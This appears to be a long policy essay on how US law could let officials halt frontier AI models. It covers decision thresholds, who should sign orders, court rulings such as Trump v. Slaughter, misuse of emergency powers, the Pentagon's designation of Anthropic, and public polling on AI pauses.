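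Officials should halt the model when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability that a halt is justified, L is the loss a justified halt would avoid, and C is the cost of a mistaken halt. This is equivalent to p > C/(C + L). If C is $20 billion and L is $380 billion, the threshold is 20/400, or 5 percent.

| Situation | C | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $20 billion | $380 billion | 5% |
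| A mistaken halt costs twice as much | $40 billion | $380 billion | 9.5% |
| A halt avoids only half the loss | $20 billion | $190 billion | 9.5% |
| Both mistakes cost the same | $20 billion | $20 billion | 50% |
| A mistaken halt is three times as costly | $60 billion | $20 billion | 75% |
| The avoided loss is enormous | $20 billion | $20 trillion | 0.1% |

The third row could apply if attackers had a similar model from another company, or if copies of the weights were already circulating. If Congress required officials to prove that a disaster was more likely than not, it would be assuming, as in the fourth row, that a mistaken halt is as bad as a missed disaster.

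A low threshold would also produce many mistaken halts. Suppose that one frontier model in 100 is dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the test would flag 9 dangerous models and 99 safe ones. A flagged model would have about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous. That is above the 5 percent threshold, so halting would be worth it under the formula, even though 11 out of 12 halts would be mistakes. But an agency with that record would struggle to keep the support of Congress or the public, and companies might stop taking its warnings seriously.

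Critics particularly distrust the formula when L is very large. If someone values the loss from human extinction at $20 quadrillion, the threshold falls to one in a million, and nobody could show that any new model was safer than that. The decision would then depend on the size of the imagined disaster and hardly at all on evidence about the model. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a rule against taking any chance of catastrophe gives no guidance, because both acting and failing to act may carry such a chance. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

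Conversely, a company could inflate C, the cost of a halt, by claiming that halting its model would delay a cure for cancer or let China win a war. C would then be so large that no halt was ever justified. Extinction would still be an enormous loss, so leaving it out of the formula would be a mistake. A better safeguard is to require a minimum probability of harm, such as 1 percent, and evidence of a specific way the model could cause it. Even then, nobody can reliably tell a 3 percent risk from a 6 percent one, so the formula is more useful for exposing officials' assumptions than for deciding whether to halt.

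### Short orders on weak evidence

Officials could limit the harm from mistakes by starting with a short order and requiring more evidence to extend it. Perez recommends orders that expire quickly unless officials make a new case for renewing them.

A short halt can require as much evidence as a long one. If the danger is equally likely to strike on any day, a week-long halt is less disruptive than a 90-day halt but prevents proportionately less harm, so the threshold for justifying it is the same. A short order is valuable because officials can use the time to investigate.

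Suppose the $20 billion in the example is the cost of a mistaken 90-day halt, so a mistaken week costs about $1.6 billion. Officials think there is a 3 percent chance that the model is dangerous, which is too low to justify the full halt. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $11.4 billion (3 percent of $380 billion). Now suppose a week of tests would catch half of all dangerous models and raise no false alarms. A week-long order would have an expected cost of about $7.3 billion, made up of $1.6 billion for the week and $5.7 billion for the dangers the tests might miss. The short order is therefore better than doing nothing, even though the model is probably safe.

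If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1.5 percent, and officials should let the order end. Extending it should therefore require new evidence, or at least a good reason why officials could not finish the tests. A short order can also be worthwhile without tests if it prevents something irreversible, such as a company publishing a model's weights the next day.

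A law could allow a first order of seven days if officials could point to specific facts suggesting a serious danger, a standard much like reasonable suspicion. To extend the order by 60 days, they would have to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. After that, Congress could require clear and convincing evidence, though this standard might force officials to lift the halt on a model whose danger was real but hard to prove.

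Congress could pause the seven-day clock while a company withholds evidence that a judge has ordered it to produce, so that the company could not stall until the first order expired.

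## Who should decide

A halt law has to name someone to weigh the evidence and sign the order, and the bills in Congress differ on who that should be. The AI Kill Switch Act names the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FRONTIER Act names the Secretary of Commerce, while a U.S. Senate bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would give the order. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, criticize proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Both criticisms are fair, but a company is more likely to obey an order from someone with clear authority to give it.

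### The president or a cabinet secretary

A president can act faster than anyone else. The president can command every department, see all the intelligence and settle a dispute between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department with one phone call. Voters also know whom to blame if the decision is wrong.

The main objection to letting the president order a halt is that nobody else has to agree. A presidential order is also harder to challenge, because the general law on judicial review of agencies does not cover the president personally. Heath (2026) makes a similar complaint in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, saying that President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI relies on broad discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

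A cabinet secretary has expert staff, and companies can sue a department in the usual way. But each department has its own weaknesses. Commerce exists partly to promote American business. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency would recognize an attack on a hospital but might know little about a training run. Energy has supercomputers and weapons scientists but little experience regulating software companies.

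Lieu compares the powers in his bill to those of the Food and Drug Administration, which orders contaminated food off the shelves, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which removes hazardous products. The comparison is reasonable, but both agencies face checks that his bill lacks. A food company gets a chance to recall the product voluntarily, and then a hearing within two days of an order. The commission generally has to hold a hearing before it orders a recall, or ask a federal judge to act if the hazard is imminent.

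If the law gives the power to a cabinet secretary, the president can still influence the decision by threatening to fire the secretary. In 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned, and a third official complied. Nixon got his way, but the public learned from the resignations that something was wrong. Requiring a secretary's signature would similarly not stop a determined president, but a resignation or firing could alert the public.

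### What remains of an independent agency

For about 90 years, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could fire only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended most of that protection on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, and the Court held, 6 to 3, that the law protecting her job was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and that the president must control everyone who uses that power.

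An order to halt an AI model would be that kind of act. Congress could still create an AI commission, or the review agency that Rasser proposed in War on the Rocks, but the president could probably fire its leaders at will.

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Congress keep protecting the governors of the Federal Reserve from removal, citing the bank's distinct history. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts gave the Federal Reserve and the ordinary federal courts as examples of offices without executive power. It would be a bad idea for Congress to use this exception by giving the halt power to the Federal Reserve, though it could try. Central bankers know little about AI, and a power to shut down software companies has nothing to do with the history that justified the exception.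 The dissenters in *Slaughter* also asked how far the Federal Reserve could change before it lost its protection.

A commission could still be useful for its expertise and its public votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could also require a supermajority, so a commission would need at least one vote from the minority party. It warns that this could slow an agency down or stop it from acting.

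A supermajority rule for an AI halt would protect companies better than it would protect the public. If a five-member commission needed four votes to order a halt, a president who fired the two members who opposed an unjustified halt would still have only three votes. But a president who opposed a justified halt could block it by firing two members and leaving their seats empty.

*Slaughter* also weakens some existing checks. The National Transportation Safety Board, which reviews the FAA's emergency orders against pilots and airlines, decides cases within the executive branch, so the president may now be able to fire its members at will. Of the three parties that must approve a seizure under the Orderly Liquidation Authority, only the Federal Reserve clearly remains independent.

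### Why Congress can't simply cancel an order

Congress used to give officials powers while reserving the right to cancel individual decisions. One such law let either chamber overrule officials who allowed a foreigner to stay in the country. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, officials suspended his deportation, and the House voted to deport him anyway. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled, 7 to 2, that the House's vote had no legal effect. To change someone's legal rights, both chambers must pass a measure and send it to the president to sign or veto.

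Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha*, an AI law can't let Congress cancel a halt order by passing a resolution that doesn't go to the president. Ohio's legislature can cancel a health order that way because *Chadha* doesn't bind the states.

However, Congress can write the law so that each halt order expires on a set date unless new legislation extends it. Either chamber could then end a halt by doing nothing, which is close to the power the House tried to use against Chadha. The disadvantage is that a president who no longer wanted the halt could veto the extension, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to keep the model offline. A filibuster by 41 senators could also block an extension, so the original law should limit debate and guarantee a vote.

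Congress would be a poor choice to issue the first order because it is slow and the Constitution forbids it to punish a named person or company without a trial. An order to halt might not count as punishment, since a federal appeals court held in 2024 that the law against TikTok did not, but a company named in the order would still have another argument for challenging it in court.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that the executive branch should get Congress's approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Congress can take its time because the government isn't using the system yet. In an emergency, however, approval of a halt has to come after the order.

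### Asking a judge

Federal judges have life tenure, and *Slaughter* does not change that. A judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side, and the order normally lasts up to 14 days. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if a company refused to stop a dangerous system, the realistic way to force it would be through the courts.

But a judge can't start a case. Someone in the government must notice the danger and ask for an order, and most judges would depend on that person's experts.

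An American labor law shows how a president and a judge can share a decision. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a president who thinks a strike or lockout endangers national health or safety appoints a board to report on it. The attorney general can then ask a federal court to stop the strike or lockout for up to 80 days. In October 2002, President Bush used this procedure to reopen 29 West Coast ports. He appointed the board on a Monday, and by the next night it had reported and a judge had ordered work to resume.

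The Supreme Court upheld the Taft-Hartley procedure in 1959, rejecting the argument that it made judges do the executive's job. An AI law could copy the procedure with little constitutional risk. The government would find it harder to prove an emergency, though, because the danger would be less visible than closed ports.

### How much does it help to require agreement?

Suppose three officials judge independently, and each would approve 90 percent of justified halts. The chance that all three approve a justified halt is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent. The chance that at least two approve it is 97.2 percent.

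The table also gives the estimated average cost of each rule's mistakes, using the example from the discussion of evidence, in which a mistaken halt costs $20 billion and a missed danger costs $380 billion. The last two columns assume that 5 percent or 1 percent of proposed halts are justified.

| Who must approve | Justified halts approved | Mistaken halts approved | Average cost if 5% are justified | Average cost if 1% are justified |
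|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% | $5.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| One official alone | 90% | 10% | $3.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Both of two | 81% | 1% | $3.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | $1.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% | $5.2 billion | $1.0 billion |

Requiring all three officials to agree almost eliminates mistaken halts, but it also blocks more than a quarter of justified ones. When 5 percent of proposals are justified, this rule is worse than letting one official decide. Requiring two of the three to agree is the best rule in both columns.

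Nobody has measured how often officials would be right about an AI model, so the 90 and 10 percent figures are only illustrations. The mathematical model is better for comparing rules than for predicting results. For example, if three independent officials are equally reliable and each is right more than half the time, a majority of them will be right more often than one official alone.

Korean law comes close to the table's first row. According to Perez, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Judging by the arithmetic, such a law would cause many mistaken shutdowns. Perez worries instead that the power would fail in an emergency because it is spread across the whole government and no institution is responsible for it. Perez is probably right,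 because an official who knows that many others could act has an excuse to wait.

### When the deciders are not independent

The calculation assumes that the officials make mistakes independently, meaning that when a halt is unjustified, one official's approval doesn't make the others' approval more likely. Three cabinet secretaries would rarely meet that condition.

Suppose the president is as reliable as each of the three secretaries, and that half the time the president makes a preference known and all three follow it. The chance that all three approve a mistaken halt then rises from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. If they always follow the president, the chance is 10 percent, the same as for one person deciding alone.

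A shared briefing can do similar damage even if everyone is honest. Suppose the government's only technical report wrongly describes a safe model as dangerous 5 percent of the time, and the officials then respond as they would to a real danger. All three would approve about 3.7 percent of mistaken halts, 37 times the share the simple calculation predicts. Adding a second team of analysts would help more than adding a fourth official.

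OpenAI wants to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The center would be an obvious source for the first report. The second report should come from outside the Commerce Department, perhaps from an Energy Department laboratory, and its analysts should run their own tests before reading the first.

Officials may also vote differently when they know that others must agree. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that requiring juries to be unanimous can, in theory, lead them to convict more innocent people. A juror's vote to convict matters only if everyone else votes the same way, so a juror with doubts may assume that the others know better and vote to convict. The third official asked to approve a halt could reason the same way. Officials should record their views before they see anyone else's.

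Agreement also takes time. If each official takes anywhere from 0 to 24 hours to decide, with every time equally likely, a decision from one official takes 12 hours on average and a decision from all three takes 18. If the law requires only two of the three to agree, the average is still 12 hours, because nobody has to wait for the slowest. Six extra hours hardly matter if the danger is 30 days away, but they matter a great deal if a model is already breaking into computers.

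### A halt in stages

A law could avoid much of this delay by letting one official act briefly and requiring more approval as the halt gets longer. For example:

- One secretary could order a halt of up to seven days.
- Several deciders would have to agree to extend it to 60 days.
- Congress would have to pass a law to extend it further.

Foreign intelligence law already works partly like this. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days.

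Suppose that either of two secretaries could issue the first order and that two of three other people would have to approve an extension. If each person judged independently and was right 90 percent of the time, 99 percent of justified halts would start and about 96 percent would last beyond the first week. When a halt was not justified, one would still start 19 percent of the time, but it would start and be extended only about 0.5 percent of the time. Letting either secretary act alone would make it faster to start a halt but would also cause more mistaken halts of a few days. Extension decisions should be more accurate than this estimate assumes, because officials would have had a week to test the model.

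The choice of people matters as much as the number. If two cabinet secretaries and a judge voted on an extension, the secretaries could outvote the judge, and both might be following the president. Congress should therefore require approval from the judge and at least one secretary. When 5 percent of proposals are justified, the table shows the same average harm from mistakes whether two officials must both agree or one decides alone. But the table covers only honest mistakes, and a judge's main value is in stopping a dishonest order. The law could let the government apply again if it has new evidence, so that the judge blocks fewer justified halts.

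Review by a judge adds little if the judge approves almost every request. The U.S. foreign intelligence court rejected only about a dozen of more than 30,000 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012, although it made the government change others. The high approval rate may partly reflect careful applications, but the court usually heard only the government's side. When a judge reviews an order to halt AI development, the company's lawyers should be there to argue against it.

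### Silence and absence

Lawmakers also need to decide what happens when an official or judge doesn't answer in time. The AI Kill Switch Act treats the Secretary's silence as a rejection of a company's petition, and Dodd-Frank treats a judge's silence as approval of a bank seizure. Both rules favor the government, so officials have little reason to hurry.

In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests AI chips could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if it didn't arrive. This would help if officials lost contact with a dangerous system, but a failed government server could also shut down every AI service in the country.

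A first halt order should take effect without waiting for anyone's approval. It should expire after one week unless a judge approves it, because by then the government will have had time to make its case. The law could allow one short extension if the judge needs another day or two to finish reading the evidence.

If all three members of a group must approve a halt and each is unreachable one day in ten, the group can't act on about 27 percent of days. Requiring only two of the three to approve would reduce that to 2.8 percent. The group could still act when only two members are available, but both would have to approve, so it would be more likely than usual to block a justified halt.

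Posts can stay empty for much longer. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases for more than five years, starting in January 2017. A halt law that relied on a commission could fail because the commission had too few members to act.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to act through the director of the cybersecurity agency but has no provision for when that post is empty. Under general law, the deputy would normally take over, but the president could choose certain other officials instead. That might let a president pick someone who had already agreed to approve the order. Congress could set a fixed list of substitutes for each decision-maker and require the government to publish the current names.

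### Should lifting a halt be easier than imposing one?

To make a halt easier to lift, the law should require the government to keep justifying it, rather than require the company to prove that its model is perfectly safe. Someone other than the official who imposed the halt should also be able to lift it. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick controlled both decisions and obtained promises from Anthropic about future models. If a judge could also lift a halt once the company had met the order's stated conditions, an official would have less power to demand unrelated concessions.

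But letting any one decider lift a halt would end justified halts too often. If each of three officials independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly lifting a justified halt, the chance that at least one would do so is 27.1 percent. Frequent renewals create a similar risk. Under a two-of-three rule, a justified halt has a 2.8 percent chance of ending by mistake at each renewal, or about 25 percent over ten independent renewals. Ackerman's rising vote thresholds would increase that risk further. Halting a model that remains dangerous for years therefore requires a law from Congress that lasts longer than 60 days.

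Restrictions should also be harder to lift when officials could not reimpose them. One official's approval could be enough to let engineers run the model on a sealed network, because someone could shut it down again the next morning. Allowing the company to publish the weights should require as many approvals as extending the halt, because no later order could recover copies that others had already downloaded.

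## Misuse and emergencies that never end

President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency on November 14, 1979, ten days after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran freed the last hostages in January 1981, but the emergency continued, and President Trump renewed it again in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. If an official could renew an AI halt order as easily, a company might stay shut down long after the danger had passed.

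### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a Senate committee found four emergencies still in force, including the one President Roosevelt had declared over bank runs in 1933, according to a History.com article by Little. Congress ended them with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which also requires presidents to announce new emergencies publicly and name the laws they intend to use. Each new emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

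The act does not define an emergency or list the powers a president gains by declaring one, which are scattered across other laws. There are more than 130 of these powers, including one concerning the disposal of garbage at sea, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Nearly 100 have no meaningful condition apart from the declaration itself, according to Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*.

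Congress originally kept the right to cancel an emergency by a majority vote of both chambers. Since the *Chadha* ruling, it has needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end an emergency against the president's wishes. Congress seems to have ended only one, the COVID-19 emergency. President Biden signed the resolution ending it a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

The number of emergencies in force has grown from 38 in February 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2021), to the 48 in The Preamble's title. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025. President Trump passed that number in his first year back in office, according to beSpacific's *How Trump Used 10 Emergency Declarations to Justify Hundreds of Actions* (2025), a repost of a New York Times analysis.

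The Brennan Center's list shows what happened to the 33 emergencies that presidents declared under the act from November 1979 to September 14, 2001:

| Outcome by June 2026 | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| A president ended it | 22 |
| Presidents were still renewing it | 9 |
| It expired because no president renewed it | 1 |
| No president ever formally ended or renewed it | 1 |

Most of these emergencies ended, often because a foreign conflict was over, but almost never because of the yearly expiry date. The one emergency that expired, over Russian uranium, did so a year after President Obama declared a new one to protect the same property. Another, over Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of a mistake about dates, and President Trump then renewed it as usual.

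President George W. Bush declared one of the nine surviving emergencies in August 2001 to keep export controls in place after the law authorizing them expired. Congress replaced most of that law in 2018, but President Trump renewed the emergency in August 2025.

Few Americans have heard of the 33 emergencies, all but two of which involved IEEPA, the law behind most economic sanctions. The best-known cases drew attention because people objected to them, so they make misuse look more common than it probably is. But foreigners whose property the government freezes often have little chance of challenging the freeze in an American court, so a lack of controversy is weak evidence that an emergency was justified.

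### Three emergencies with disputed purposes

Title 42 of the U.S. Code lets health officials keep people out of the country if they might bring in a disease. On March 20, 2020, the CDC used this power to let border agents expel migrants before they could apply for asylum. The Associated Press later reported that the agency's experts had refused to support the order, and that Vice President Mike Pence told the CDC's director to issue it anyway. The health argument had some merit in March 2020, when border stations were crowded and nobody had a vaccine. It became much weaker over the next three years, as agents carried out more than 2.5 million expulsions.

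The CDC tried to end the Title 42 border expulsions in May 2022, but a federal judge in Louisiana blocked it because the agency had not taken public comments first. That December the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to keep the expulsions going while a group of states argued for them. Justice Gorsuch, who dissented, pointed out that the states were worried about migration, not COVID-19. The policy ended only when the public health emergency expired in May 2023.

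A competitor, or a state that disliked a model, might similarly sue to keep an AI halt in place after officials decided to lift it. Congress could prevent this by letting officials lift an order without a public comment period.

The border-wall emergency began with a budget dispute. President Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion in early 2019 and got $1.375 billion, after a 35-day government shutdown. He signed the budget on February 15 and declared an emergency the same day, mainly to take another $3.6 billion from military construction. He told reporters that he "didn't need to do this" but wanted to build the wall faster, in effect admitting that the emergency was a matter of convenience. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended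 it in January 2021.

President Trump declared an energy emergency on January 20, 2025, because of what he called insufficient energy production. The Energy Department cited the declaration that May when it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before the plant was due to close. The plant's owner had not asked for the order. The department issued the order under a separate law, which limits such orders to 90 days but allows renewals, and renewed this one in August and November. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day halt orders could also be renewed, but only with a new finding each time.

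Diamond argues that the energy emergency was a way around environmental law, because the same administration was blocking wind farms. Supporters can reply that electricity demand was rising quickly and that coal plants can run when there is no wind. That is a fair reason to prefer coal, but this administration also ordered work to stop on half-built wind farms, which a government that really expected a shortage would not have done. Diamond works for an environmental law group, but he also criticizes President Biden for using the COVID-19 emergency to cancel student debt.

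### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of how officials might use a security power against an AI company, although it did not involve a declared national emergency. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

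On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, and to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

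Judge Rita Lin ruled on the first law on August 27, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The government's only justification on file, in a four-page memo written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, was that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the company had no way to access a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because the Defense Production Act is for companies the country needs. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to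 a contract.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon on the second law. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it does not work as the buyer wants. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary and that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why," according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The majority found it enough that the company trains limits into each new version of Claude. The judges found no retaliation, because in their view the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about deceptive sabotage, and that the majority had made any supplier that openly enforces its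 own terms a security threat.

The two rulings are partly compatible. Only the first law mentions an "adversary", and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The courts still disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals court gave a good explanation of why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not of why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, so Lin's account of the whole episode is more convincing.

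For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

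### How officials could misuse a halt order

An official might be able to use the AI Kill Switch Act against a company he disliked without making a false finding. The Act's triggers are loose enough that most large developers have probably had an incident in ordinary use that fits one. Some people suspected this kind of targeting in June 2026, when the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with hacking abilities similar to Fable's, according to Rozenshtein.

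Even a short halt could benefit a competitor. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $8 billion in sales over 60 days, and some of its customers would sign contracts elsewhere and not come back. Without bribing anyone, a competitor could test its rival's models thoroughly and report every fault, while leaving others to find the faults in its own models. Outside warnings are too useful to ban, but the law could require officials to disclose the source of the evidence to the company and the judge, and to run the same test on the informant's models.

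An official may gain more from threatening a halt than from ordering one. The public learned the details of Hegseth's ultimatum because Anthropic refused it and sued. If the company had given in, it would have had little reason to complain, and the episode might have looked like an ordinary contract negotiation. Successful threats are therefore likely to be missing from the record, which partly offsets the extra attention disputed cases get. Congress could require officials to publish any promise a company makes to avoid or end a halt, and could make promises unrelated to the danger unenforceable.

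Officials could also refuse to halt a dangerous model because they like the company that made it. The law forcing a sale of TikTok took effect on January 19, 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. The law allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days. President Trump, who credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept postponing enforcement for about a year, until investors took over the American business. No court made him enforce it. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), judges have generally let agencies decide when not to act.

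This kind of misuse is harder to prevent, because a company that benefits from leniency won't sue. Congress could strengthen the FRONTIER Act's reporting duty for outside auditors by giving the Secretary of Commerce a deadline to answer each warning in writing, with a copy to the intelligence committees. It could also let a court enforce the deadline by ordering the government to issue a signed decision, though not to halt development.

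### Which safeguards have worked

Sunset clauses work badly when the official who benefits from a power can renew it alone, as the president can under the National Emergencies Act. They have worked better when someone else had to agree to the renewal. For example, Pennsylvania's COVID-19 emergency ended soon after voters gave legislators control over extensions.

A requirement for **approval by Congress** would have ended the border-wall emergency within weeks, since majorities in both chambers opposed it. Under the present rule, 59 senators were not enough to end it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have ended any national emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to keep it. Committees in both chambers approved it in 2024 with only one vote against, but nobody has reintroduced it in the current Congress, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of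 Emergency Powers* (2026). Even with an approval requirement, a Congress controlled by the president's party might approve a halt aimed at a company the president disliked, and a Congress hostile to the president might end a necessary halt.

**Published findings** do not stop a determined president. Trump publicly explained the energy emergency, then renewed it a year later without adding to the explanation. Findings matter when a judge can compare them with the facts. In December 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on five offshore wind farms, citing national security. Diamond reports that five courts blocked the stoppage. A judge appointed by Trump also blocked a National Guard deployment in Oregon after concluding that the president's determination was "simply untethered to facts." These precedents are encouraging for AI companies, although a judge can understand a protest or a wind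 farm more easily than a test of an unfinished model.

Anthropic's lawsuit also made the government explain how far its order went. Justice Department lawyers told Judge Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth's original announcement had not allowed this.

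**Equal treatment of similar models** has little track record as a requirement, but it would have been a useful test in Anthropic's case. Once the government admitted that Claude was no riskier than its competitors, its only remaining justification was its distrust of the company. Ordinary law offers less help, because under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), criminal defendants who claim selective prosecution must first show that prosecutors spared similar people, which few can do, before they get access to the prosecution's files.

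An AI law could require officials to run the same tests on comparable models, perhaps within 14 days of a halt order, and publish the results, or give them to a judge if they were too dangerous to publish. Officials should not have to wait for those results before stopping the first model. An official might halt a harmless competitor too, just to look consistent, so each order would still need its own evidence.

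In **pretext review**, a judge checks whether an official's stated reason is the real one. The main precedent is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), about a plan to ask people on the 2020 census whether they were citizens. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court held that asking the question could have been reasonable. But it rejected the plan, 5 to 4, because Ross's explanation was "contrived," and the government dropped the question.

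Courts look less closely when the government cites national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries, also by 5 to 4, despite Trump's earlier calls to keep Muslims out. The majority found the stated security reasons plausible enough. An AI halt would nearly always come with a security reason, so a company challenging one would often need the kind of evidence that Hegseth and Trump posted on social media, and more careful officials would not provide it. Diamond suggests that when an administration has repeatedly misled judges, they should hold hearings and order it to hand over more documents.

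Pretext review is also slow. The Supreme Court decided the census case 15 months after Ross announced the question. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation, although she had issued a preliminary one much sooner. At the pace of either case, a 60-day halt would be over before the final ruling.

With AI, an official can also have a bad motive for stopping a model that really is dangerous. The census case ended well because the country did not urgently need the question. But a judge who canceled a halt order because its stated reason was a pretext might release a model that was breaking into hospital computer systems. A better rule would remove the biased official from the decision and give someone else a few days to review the evidence while the model stayed off.

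## Whether such a law could pass before a crisis

By early December 2026, neither chamber of Congress had passed a bill to let the government halt frontier AI, although most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected no action soon.

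### Support for a pause and for a power to order one

In September 2026, Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48 percent said AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Among Harris voters, 58 percent supported a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. The margin of error was 2.2 points.

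Support for a pause depends heavily on how the question is worded. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent of 1,509 adults favored one in the summer of 2025. Its question attributed the idea to "some experts" and said the pause would last until stronger regulations were in place. When Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* gave people four options in September 2026, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it.

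The apparent drop in support for a pause probably arose because many people who accept a pause in a yes-or-no question prefer a slowdown when they can choose one. Support is unlikely to have really fallen by more than half in a year when AI models began hacking companies by themselves.

None of these questions was about whether the government should be able to order a halt. Someone could want companies to pause voluntarily but distrust any official with the power to force them, or oppose a pause today but want the government to have that power in an emergency.

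The closest evidence is fairly favorable to a halt law. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. AIPI, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, just before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that they preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent.

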